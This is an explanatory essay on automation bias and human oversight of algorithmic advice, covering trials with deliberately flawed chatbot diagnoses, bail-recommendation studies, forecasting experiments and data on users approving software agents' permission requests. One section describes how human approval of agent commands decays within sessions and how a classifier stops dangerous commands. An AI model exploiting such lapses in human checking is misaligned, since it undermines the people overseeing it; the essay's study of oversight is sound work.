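Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice, for instance by cutting the feed on a recommendation based on a faulty sensor, even though a second thermometer on her screen shows a normal temperature. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If the reactor overheats and the AI recommends nothing, she may not look at the thermometers. An error of omission is even harder to find in the log, since there was no recommendation to accept.

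The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that the two errors had different causes. People made errors of omission because their vigilance declined, and errors of commission because they failed to consider other information and believed that the automated aid had better judgement than they did. An alarm that wakes a drowsy operator might therefore prevent an error of omission but not one of commission, because an alert operator can still believe that the aid's judgement is better.

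### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Twenty-two physicians received the chatbot's recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

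Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The physicians' top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 percentage points for the reasoning score and 18 for the top-choice diagnosis.

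These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the flawed group received sound advice on three of its six cases. If those physicians matched the control group on those three, they would have scored about 62% on the other three. Some of them may not have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

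But the control group had correct AI advice, so the trial can't show how well physicians would have done alone. Part of the gap may exist because correct advice improved the control group's results. The trial does show that trained physicians are still vulnerable, but it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course made them less so.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured how clinicians performed alone as well as with AI. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. The AI produced the errors itself, but the researchers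 chose the six cases so that three contained at least one prediction they had classed as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions. For the other 134, the AI withheld the potentially harmful ones and displayed a message saying it deferred to the clinician. The results below are for the conditions with potentially harmful predictions.

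| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to treat conditions that patients did not have and to leave real ones untreated. When the AI withheld those predictions, unneeded treatment fell to its normal level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. They had all confirmed beforehand that the lack of a prediction did not mean that a condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have assumed it did anyway, or that the conditions the AI did mention came to mind more easily. Either would resemble an error of omission. The increase in missed treatments was small among clinicians who had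 used such tools before, but the study was too small for a firm comparison.

The clinicians always did the three cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference from that baseline. This problem does not affect the comparison between the two groups with AI, because clinicians were randomly assigned to them.

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists were much less accurate when they received wrong advice after a run of correct advice. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Accuracy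 among inexperienced radiologists fell further, from 80% to 20%.

Other doctors have coped much better with bad advice. Sivaraman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 228 US critical care physicians treated complex sepsis cases on paper. Some received a single recommended treatment, which an expert panel had judged optimal in only 32% of cases. They still chose an optimal treatment 56% of the time, compared with 47% for unaided decisions. That difference could be chance, but they clearly chose optimal treatments more often than the advice recommended them.

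These physicians showed some automation bias. They chose the exact treatment recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with the 8% in which unaided physicians would have chosen it, and the increase was not significantly larger when the advice was good. They did well overall largely because many of them changed a poor recommendation into a similar but better treatment. Sepsis doctors may also be used to disagreement about such cases. Without AI, they chose between them an average of nearly eight different treatments for the same patient, so they may have treated a strange recommendation as just another opinion.

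### How often accepted errors do harm

The advice in all of these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. The experiments measure what happens when advice is wrong, but the harm in practice also depends on how often it is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which eight pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI system. Diagnoses were less accurate with AI in 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total. Pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 of these, or 0.2% of the total.

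The trial also found 93 observations in which the pathologist's diagnosis matched an AI error. In 81 of them, the same pathologist had already been wrong without the AI. An investigator who saw only the final diagnoses might have blamed automation bias for all 93, although it could explain at most 12. The AI may still have done harm in the other 81, since a pathologist who sees her mistake confirmed has less reason to look again.

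When a system is nearly always right, people who accept all its recommendations will do little harm, so a low rate of harm does not show that the pathologists were checking carefully. The difference between checking and not checking would appear only if the system got worse, for instance after a laboratory changed how it stained tissue.

### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

People also accept advice that they doubt. In a small study of mostly nurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. The study suggests that they may have accepted this advice because it seemed plausible, saved effort or was hard to verify. Another possible reason is that a mistake is easier to defend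 if the system recommended it.

Albright studied this possibility by using a change in Kentucky law as a natural experiment. An algorithm there rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. Court officers could tell judges this rating when they telephoned for a bail decision. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. The state calculated the ratings as before. If judges had been using the algorithm only for information, a recommendation based on ratings they already had should not have changed their decisions.

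Before the law, about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail. Afterwards, their share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The data cover about 131,000 cases.

But the law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which some had previously ignored, so part of the rise could have come from new information. Albright estimated that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases before the law. She then compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the law, and adjusted for judges who were seeing the ratings for the first time. For defendants near the line, the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. The rate just above the line was 16%, so this was a relative increase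 of 30–40%.

She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points for this group too, although a judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that these defendants are low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for one kind of mistake. If a judge releases someone without money bail and he commits a crime, the public can see her mistake, whereas any mistake in setting bail that he can't pay stays hidden. She therefore has a reason to be strict even when she thinks release is right. After the law changed, a judge whose decision went wrong could point out that she had followed the legislature's recommendation.

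The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure how much blame judges faced or expected. Judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, even if they expected no protection from blame. Acceptance also did not become automatic, as judges still refused lenient bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended it. To override the recommendation, they only had to say a few words to the court officer, such as "flight risk".

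### Recommendations as defaults

A recommendation can also make other choices riskier for the person deciding. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a mathematical model in which the recommendation becomes a default, and anyone who departs from it and turns out to be wrong faces an extra penalty. The penalty might be an audit, public criticism or stronger regret.

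In the chemical plant, let *N* be the cost of a needless cut in the feed and *M* the cost of failing to make a necessary one. The operator estimates the probability *q* that the reactor will overheat without a cut, taking into account everything she knows, including the AI's advice. If she leaves the feed alone, the expected cost is *qM*. If she cuts it, the expected cost is (1 − *q*)*N*. She should therefore leave it alone only if

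*q* ≤ *N*/(*N* + *M*)

Now suppose she faces an extra penalty *D* for a mistake made against the AI's recommendation. This adds *D* to *M* if the AI recommended a cut, and to *N* if it recommended leaving the feed alone. With *N* = 1, *M* = 10 and *D* = 5, the highest risk at which she leaves the feed alone changes as follows.

| AI's recommendation | Formula | Highest risk of overheating at which she leaves the feed alone |
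|---|---|---|
| None, or no extra cost for overriding | *N*/(*N* + *M*) | 9.1% |
| Cut the feed | *N*/(*N* + *M* + *D*) | 6.3% |
| Leave the feed alone | (*N* + *D*)/(*N* + *M* + *D*) | 37.5% |

If the AI recommends leaving the feed alone and she puts the risk of overheating at 30%, she should cut the feed. But her personal loss from a needless cut would now be six times the plant's loss, so she accepts the recommendation. Her private information goes unused because she has a reason not to act on it, not because she overestimated the AI or stopped paying attention.

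McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that people in this position follow recommendations too often. Their model assumes that the operator would otherwise weigh the two kinds of mistake as her employer does. The judges Albright studied probably did not, since they had more to fear from a release that went wrong than from needless detention. For such judges, a recommendation that makes release easier to defend could correct an existing bias toward detention. Whether extra acceptance is good or bad therefore depends partly on which mistakes the operator already feared.

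Two remedies follow from the model. If people are afraid to reject a particular recommendation, the algorithm should make it less often, and when the algorithm is uncertain, it can make no recommendation and leave the operator to use her own judgement. The second remedy works in the model because the operator treats the absence of a recommendation as neutral, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment did not, and they missed treatments that patients needed.

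### Approving the actions of software agents

Software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, can request approval far more often than systems used in reactors or courts. For example, Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

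Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these permission requests. The company also writes that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Even a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show how often users refuse the dangerous ones. For example, a programmer who approves 970 of 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, may have refused all five along with 25 harmless ones she disliked, or she may have approved all five.

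Tests with commands that are known to be dangerous are more informative. Hyrax, a software blog that discusses Anthropic's data, reports that human testers stopped such a command in 143 of 1,053 attempts, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This decline is better evidence of routine approval than the 97%, because people missed a larger share of the dangerous commands after many requests. An automatic classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. A full comparison would also need to include how many harmless commands each blocked.

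Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual commands by reflex. That is plausible, since a plan is shorter than the work that follows and arrives while the user is thinking about what she wants. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach. The 39% therefore shows that people use their authority over plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

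All of these figures come from Anthropic, which published them while arguing for a new default in its own product that lets a classifier handle approvals users used to give themselves. The company therefore had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Testers may also take less care than programmers whose own files are at risk. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% within a session makes it hard to believe that each click represents a decision.

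### Whether accountability makes people check

A common reply is that people will check a recommendation if they have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment supports this. Participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

This result fits the calculation about when checking is worthwhile. If an operator must answer for every mistake, accepting an error has worse consequences for her, so *L* rises and a check is more likely to be worth her time. If all mistakes become worse for her in the same proportion, *N* and *M* rise together and the level of risk at which she acts stays the same, so she has no new reason to agree with the machine.

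Many workplaces hold people more accountable for rejecting a recommendation than for accepting it. Kentucky's judges, for example, had to give a reason only when they rejected one. Albright also describes a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after his office set low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics complained partly that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Someone who sees this happen to a colleague may well learn to follow recommendations rather than examine them. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, this kind of accountability raises *D* and also makes checks less useful, because the operator is less willing to act on what she finds.

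The sepsis experiment suggests that the AI's advice can itself make a doctor feel accountable. One physician wrote that it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient", because it felt as if someone were judging the decision. But the evidence is weak, since only seven participants reported that the AI made them think harder or look at the case again.

Holding people accountable also doesn't show them which recommendations to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial of 72 physicians with AI training, in which half of the chatbot's recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations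 alone. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light would also be of little use if the other models made the same mistake as the chatbot.

An employer who wants accountability to encourage staff to check recommendations has to review the ones they accept as well as the ones they reject. At the chemical plant, a supervisor could pick twenty accepted feed cuts each month, ask the operator what she looked at before accepting each one, and compare her answers with the sensor records. If the supervisor asks only about rejected cuts, the operator can most easily avoid questions by pressing "Execute".

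## Modifying: why adjustable recommendations are used more, and what the changes do to accuracy

Some systems let operators change a recommendation instead of only accepting or rejecting it. At the chemical plant, the operator can reduce the AI's recommended 10% cut in the feed to 5%. An employer might allow this so that people are more willing to use the system, or so that they can correct some of its errors. In experiments, people fairly consistently use a system more when they can change its output. Whether their changes improve accuracy depends largely on whether they have relevant information that the system lacks.

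### Algorithm aversion

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a way to reduce that aversion. In experiments they had published in 2015, participants chose between relying entirely on an algorithm's forecasts and relying entirely on their own. Most chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its record. Those who had watched it make mistakes were much more likely to choose human forecasts, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

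Almost every algorithm makes mistakes, so people who avoid imperfect algorithms will avoid nearly any algorithm whose results they can see. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey by Vrieze and Grove in which only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms to make clinical predictions.

Einhorn proposed in 1986 that people expect an algorithm to err but believe that a person could get every case right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, an earlier working-paper version, suggests another reason people may be reluctant to use algorithms. People tend to think that algorithms weigh facts more consistently but that humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions, so they may dislike being unable to step in when an algorithm seems to have got a case wrong. If so, letting them change its output should make them more willing to use it.

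People do not always avoid algorithms. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Someone who prefers an algorithm's advice to a stranger's can still prefer their own judgement to both.

### Adjustable forecasts attract more users

In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real American high school students on a national mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. These included family background and favourite subject. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned up to $5 for accurate forecasts.

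The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group chose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own. A second group had the same choice, except that anyone who chose the model could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In the third group, anyone who chose the model could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount. The fourth group didn't have to choose and saw every forecast from the model, which they could use as much or as little as they liked.

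When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could replace 10 of the forecasts.

Two later experiments tested whether this happens in other settings. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, using facts such as the weather and time of day. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people in Switzerland did the original study's task of predicting American students' test ranks, but chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. The researchers selected forecasts that never differed by more than 2 percentiles and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average.

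| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Chose the algorithm when they could not change it | Chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | Own forecasts | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles), 73% (any 10 of 20 forecasts) |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | Own forecasts | 47% | 71% (by up to 10), 71% (by up to 5), 68% (by up to 2) |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Own forecasts | 51.1% | 73.9% (by up to 50 bicycles) |
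| Sele and Chugunova | Another person's forecasts | 66% | 73% (by any amount) |

The increase was much smaller in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, probably because their participants had different options. They could change the other person's forecasts as well as the algorithm's, so the right to make changes gave them no obvious reason to prefer the algorithm. They also couldn't rely on their own judgement alone, which is what most people in the original study did when they couldn't change the model.

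People seem to want a say over any forecast that they expect to be wrong sometimes, whether it comes from an algorithm or another person. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others the forecasts of a previous participant. Letting participants change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the model from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the other person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

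### How much control people want

The published version's second study (Study 3 in the working paper) varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. Among 816 online participants, about the same share chose the model whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. Those who chose it changed its forecasts by less than the limit on average, by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles respectively.

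Changing a forecast by 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5. If participants had mainly wanted to correct the model, far fewer should have accepted so small an allowance. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that participants wanted some control over the forecast rather than a great deal of it. They tested only allowances between 2 and 10 percentiles, and note that fewer people might accept an allowance of 1 and more might accept one of 20.

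The experiment shows how to get people to use a model, which is good when the model is better than they are, but it gives no reason to regard them as a safeguard. An employer could read the result as advice to give people only token control. For example, if operators at the chemical plant resisted the AI's feed cuts, the plant could let them change a 10% cut to anything between 9.8% and 10.2%. They might well stop resisting, but no change within that range could prevent an accident.

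Bohlen and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model worked would make people accept it as readily as being allowed to change its forecasts. Half of their participants saw graphs of how each fact, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's forecast. With the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% without them. The average error was 108.8 bicycles with the graphs and 115.9 without. Both differences could easily be chance, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. The graphs may help a little, but being allowed to make changes had a much larger effect.

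### Satisfaction and confidence after errors

The participants in the first two studies chose a method before they had tried it. In the third published study, 818 people each made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and chose a method for ten more. For the first ten, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter to change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter to change the forecasts freely.

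After the first ten forecasts, people who could change the forecasts were more satisfied with their method than people who could not. Those who could change a forecast by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those with no limit. The groups differed much less in their confidence that the method had performed well, and those differences could be due to chance.

Being allowed to change the model's forecasts also seems to have improved participants' opinion of it. In the second round, 30% of those who had been allowed to make changes chose to use the forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been allowed to. People who had made changes were also more confident in the model relative to themselves. One reason may be that they had tried the task and found it hard. Those who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own, so they got no feedback that might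 have lowered their opinion of their ability.

The working paper, in which this experiment is Study 4, also compares participants' ratings of their method before and after they learned about its errors. Only people who had been unable to change the model's forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been, if anything, slightly more accurate. This comparison is not in the main text of the published version. Participants had also read about two other methods before the second rating, so those who couldn't make changes may have become less satisfied because they now knew of a method they preferred. The result suggests that control makes people more tolerant of errors, but doesn't establish it.

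Greater confidence also does not always mean better forecasts. Sele and Chugunova's participants rated their confidence in their submitted forecasts at 48 out of 100 when they could change them and 41 when they could not, but the forecasts they could change were slightly less accurate.

### Accuracy depends on the comparison

Most of these experiments found that people did better when they could change the model's forecasts. In the original study, participants who could not change the forecasts had larger errors than each of the other three groups. In the bicycle experiment, the average error was 128.3 bicycles for people who could not change the forecasts, 109.5 for those who could change them by up to 50, and 100.0 for those who could change them freely. But in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the average error was higher when participants could change the forecast they received (18.0 percentiles)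 than when they had to submit it unchanged (17.4).

These results are compatible, because the first two experiments let people ignore the model altogether. Suppose that a share *u* of people use a model they can't change and a share *v* use one they can. Let *o* be the average error of people's own forecasts, *a* the error of the model's forecasts and *m* the error of those forecasts after people have changed them. The average error across everyone is *ua* + (1 − *u*)*o* if they can't make changes and *vm* + (1 − *v*)*o* if they can. Allowing changes therefore improves accuracy if

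*v*(*o* − *m*) > *u*(*o* − *a*)

Letting people change the model's forecasts can improve overall accuracy even if the changes make those forecasts worse (*m* is larger than *a*), as long as it persuades enough people to use the model who would otherwise have relied on their own judgment.

In the second round of the third study, the average error was 18.2 percentiles for people who used the model's forecasts unchanged, 17.9 for those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 20.3 for those who could change them freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. In the second study, 47% chose to use a model whose forecasts they could not change, and 71% chose one whose forecasts they could change by up to 10 percentiles. The table combines these published figures in a rough calculation, on the assumption that 71% would also choose a model whose forecasts they could change freely.

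| Arrangement | Share who use the model | Average error of those who use it | Average error of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, no changes | 47% | 18.2 | 21.5 |
| Optional, changes up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Optional, free changes | 71% | 20.3 | 21.5 |
| Compulsory, no changes | 100% | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Compulsory, free changes | 100% | 20.3 | 20.3 |

The calculation is only illustrative, because people chose their own method in the second round and those who relied on themselves may have been more careless. But it suggests that when people can ignore the model, letting them change its recommendations freely loses about as much accuracy as it gains by getting more people to use the model. Free changes only make the results worse when people must use the model.

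In the first round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, nobody could opt out of the model. People who had to use its forecasts unchanged did significantly better than those who could change them freely, which agrees with Sele and Chugunova's result. People who could change the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles did about as well as those who had to use them unchanged.

The bicycle experiment fits this account too. The model's average error was about 80 bicycles, compared with 100 for people who changed its forecasts freely. They still did much better than the group who could not make changes, nearly half of whom had decided to ignore the model. Of the 280 participants, 68 did better than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions.

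Free use also had an advantage over limited use, because everyone in the free group saw the model's forecast before making their own. In the original study, this group's forecasts differed from the model's by an average of 8.2 percentiles, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing it. No one in the free group had an average error above 28 percentiles. People apparently start from the model's number and adjust it, which protects them from very large mistakes if the number is reasonable.

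Making recommendations adjustable may therefore improve accuracy at a hospital that lets its doctors ignore the system, but reduce it at a bank that already requires its staff to use one, unless the staff have information the system lacks.

### Which recommendations people change

Sele and Chugunova's participants did not correct the worst recommendations. If they had, an employer who wants operators to catch serious errors might have accepted a small average loss in accuracy. The researchers counted a recommendation as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles from the student's true rank, as the least accurate quarter were. Participants changed 60% of these recommendations and 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the rest. A change of 9.6 percentiles in the right direction would still leave an error of more than 16 percentiles.

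These participants changed the recommended number 63% of the time, even though it was already filled in on the screen and they could have submitted it with one click. They were as likely to change the algorithm's recommendations as another person's, but they changed the algorithm's by less. A high rate of changes is therefore no better evidence of useful checking than a high rate of overrides.

But the participants had little chance of finding the large errors, because they saw the same nine facts as the model. When a reasonable model is far wrong about a student, the most likely reason is that she did much better or worse than students with similar profiles usually do, and nothing in her profile would show this. The operator at the chemical plant has a better chance of finding a large error if it comes from a broken sensor and a second thermometer shows the true temperature. Sele and Chugunova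 acknowledge that the value of changes may depend on people's expertise and information. Participants also got no feedback during the experiment, so they could not learn whether their changes were helping.

The doctors in the sepsis experiment described earlier made better use of the freedom to modify recommendations, and many of them turned a poor recommendation into a similar but better treatment. They had medical training, while the students who made up most of Sele and Chugunova's sample were guessing about schools in another country.

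### The averaging error

Even people with private information may use it badly. Suppose an AI system forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product next week. From the same sales data, the manager would have forecast 80, but she also knows that a promotion will add 30, so her forecast is 110. After seeing the AI's figure, she splits the difference between the two forecasts and orders 105.

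If the AI is better than she is at reading the sales data, she should have taken its forecast of 100 and added the 30 units it didn't know about, which gives 130. By averaging, she makes two mistakes at once. She counts only half of the promotion, and she lets half of her own weaker reading of the sales data pull the forecast down:

100 + ½(80 − 100) + ½(30) = 105

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naïve advice weighting. People take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, and use the same weights whether or not they have valuable private information. They therefore stay too close to the algorithm when they know something important and move too far from it when they don't. In an experiment on forecasting demand for 20 products, this raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

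The following table shows the effect in the shop, on the assumption that the AI is exactly right apart from the promotion.

| What the manager does | Forecast with a promotion (true demand 130) | Error | Forecast without one (true demand 100) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the AI's forecast | 100 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Averages it with her own | 105 | 25 | 90 | 10 |
| Adds only what the AI doesn't know | 130 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

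Averaging reduces the error by 5 units on a product with a promotion and increases it by 10 on a product without one, so it is more accurate overall than accepting every AI forecast only if more than two thirds of the products have promotions. No choice of weights solves the problem. To reach 130 when the AI forecasts 100 and she forecasts 110, the manager would have to raise the AI's forecast by 30, three times the gap between the two forecasts. To reach 100 on a product without a promotion, she would have to ignore her own forecast.

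Averaging can be sensible if the manager reads the sales data about as well as the AI and they make different mistakes. The average of 80 and 100, which is 90, may then be better than either number. But she should still add the full effect of the promotion afterwards, which gives 120. Whether or not she averages, she needs to separate what only she knows from her reading of the data she and the AI share.

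People often fail to make this separation. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz on radiologists with AI assistance. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and then she and the AI each estimate the probability at 70%. If the two estimates come from independent evidence, together they justify a probability of about 84%. If both come from the same shadow on the X-ray, the AI's agreement adds little and she should stay near 70%.

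Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this failure correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their mathematical model, how much information the AI adds to what the person already knows is one of the two main influences on whether AI assistance helps. An accurate AI may add little for someone who has already seen the same evidence.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people doing a fact-checking task responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. Lack of confidence in the AI mattered less. If this is also true of the shop manager, showing her the AI's excellent record may not stop her from giving too much weight to her own reading of the sales data.

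It may help more to tell the manager which data the AI uses. If she learns that it has no data on promotions, she knows what to add. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which facts went into the algorithm's predictions, and the participants' error fell by 25%. Graphs of the model's workings had no clear effect in the bicycle experiment, perhaps because participants there had no private information and already knew that the model used the same facts they did.

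### Limits on the size of changes

Dietvorst and colleagues recommend limiting how far people can change an algorithm's forecasts. In the second round of their third study, people who could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles made smaller errors than people who could change them freely. The limit kept their forecasts closer to the model's without making them less satisfied or less willing to use it.

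In the shop, a limit of 10 units would block the most important correction. The manager who knows about the promotion and uses that knowledge properly wants to order 130, but the system stops her at 110, and the shop runs 20 units short. The limit doesn't affect the manager who averages, because her orders of 105 with a promotion and 90 without one are both within it. A stricter limit of 5 would improve her forecast without a promotion from 90 to 95, but it would hold the better manager to 105 when there is a promotion.

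A limit on the size of changes therefore works well when people have no knowledge that the algorithm lacks, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, but badly when they do have such knowledge. The researchers acknowledge this in their working paper, citing a study by Fildes and others of forecasters in supply-chain companies. The forecasters' large changes reduced error, while their small ones were unnecessary and did not help, so a limit on size would have blocked the useful changes.

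An employer could instead limit the number of changes but not their size, so that operators save them for cases where they know something important. This worked about as well as a limit on size in the first study. It did not improve accuracy in another experiment in the working paper, in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Of those allowed to replace 10 of the model's 20 forecasts, 77% chose to use the model, compared with 47% of those without that right, but the two groups were about equally accurate. People who used the model made large changes to the forecasts they picked, and those who declined it did especially badly. Replacing selected forecasts, like overriding a recommendation, helps only if a person can tell which ones are wrong, and these participants had no private information that would have let them do so.

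Balakrishnan and colleagues tested a more direct remedy in their third experiment. They steered participants away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's output using only their private information, and error fell by 34%. A shop could do the same by giving the manager a separate box for the expected effect of anything missing from the AI's data. She would type "30" for the promotion, and the system would add it to the AI's 100. She could still overestimate the promotion, but her weaker reading of the sales data would no longer affect the order.

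At the chemical plant, the limit could also depend on the direction of the change, because cutting the feed too little is more dangerous than cutting it too much. The plant might let the operator increase the cut freely but ask her to give a reason, such as the second coolant pump, before she reduces it by more than a couple of points.

### Editing an agent's plan

Software agents often propose a plan before they start work. The plan is a recommendation with many parts, and a user who can edit it can modify the recommendation. Suppose an agent proposes to update an online shop's payment software in four steps: copy the customer database, install the new version, test it and switch customers over on Friday evening. The programmer in charge knows that a sale starts on Friday, so she moves the switch to Monday. Her edit adds private information, as the shop manager's does when she adds 30 units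 to the forecast, and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

She might also rewrite the testing step because she would have done it differently. If the agent is better than she is at testing software, this edit resembles the manager's decision to mix in her own weaker reading of the sales data. It could also do more damage, because a mixture of two plans can be worse than either, while the average of two forecasts always lies between them. For example, her tests might work only with the old way of installing the software, while the agent's installation step uses a new one.

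Steps in a plan also depend on each other, so a small edit can have a large effect. If the programmer deletes the first step, copying the database, to save an hour, the later steps look the same, but she can no longer restore the database if the installation goes wrong. A limit on the number of edits would not prevent this. A company could protect particular steps, such as making a copy before any change the agent cannot undo, and let users edit the others freely.

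Letting people edit recommendations could also reduce outright rejections. Some Claude Code users who reject the agent's plans may object to only one step. The forecasting experiments suggest that people would accept more plans if they could make small edits, but a forecast is a single number that a participant can change in a few seconds. A plan is harder to edit well because the programmer has to understand how its steps fit together, which involves much of the work of checking it.

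## How keeping control affects operators' trust and confidence

Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people change a model's forecasts made them more satisfied with their forecasting method but hardly more confident in it. The word "confidence" can cover both attitudes, and others. An operator who says she is confident in the plant's AI system might mean that she trusts its advice, trusts her own judgement when she uses it, likes making decisions this way, or wants to keep using the system. Researchers measure each of these differently.

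| Attitude | Question for the operator | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | Will its advice help me run the reactor safely? | Ratings of how trustworthy the system or its information is |
| Confidence in her own judgement | How sure am I that the feed should stay as it is? | A rating she gives before she sees the advice |
| Satisfaction with the process | Am I happy with how I reached this decision? | A rating afterwards |
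| Willingness to use it again | Would I choose this system for my next shift? | A rating of how likely she is to do so, or an actual choice between methods |

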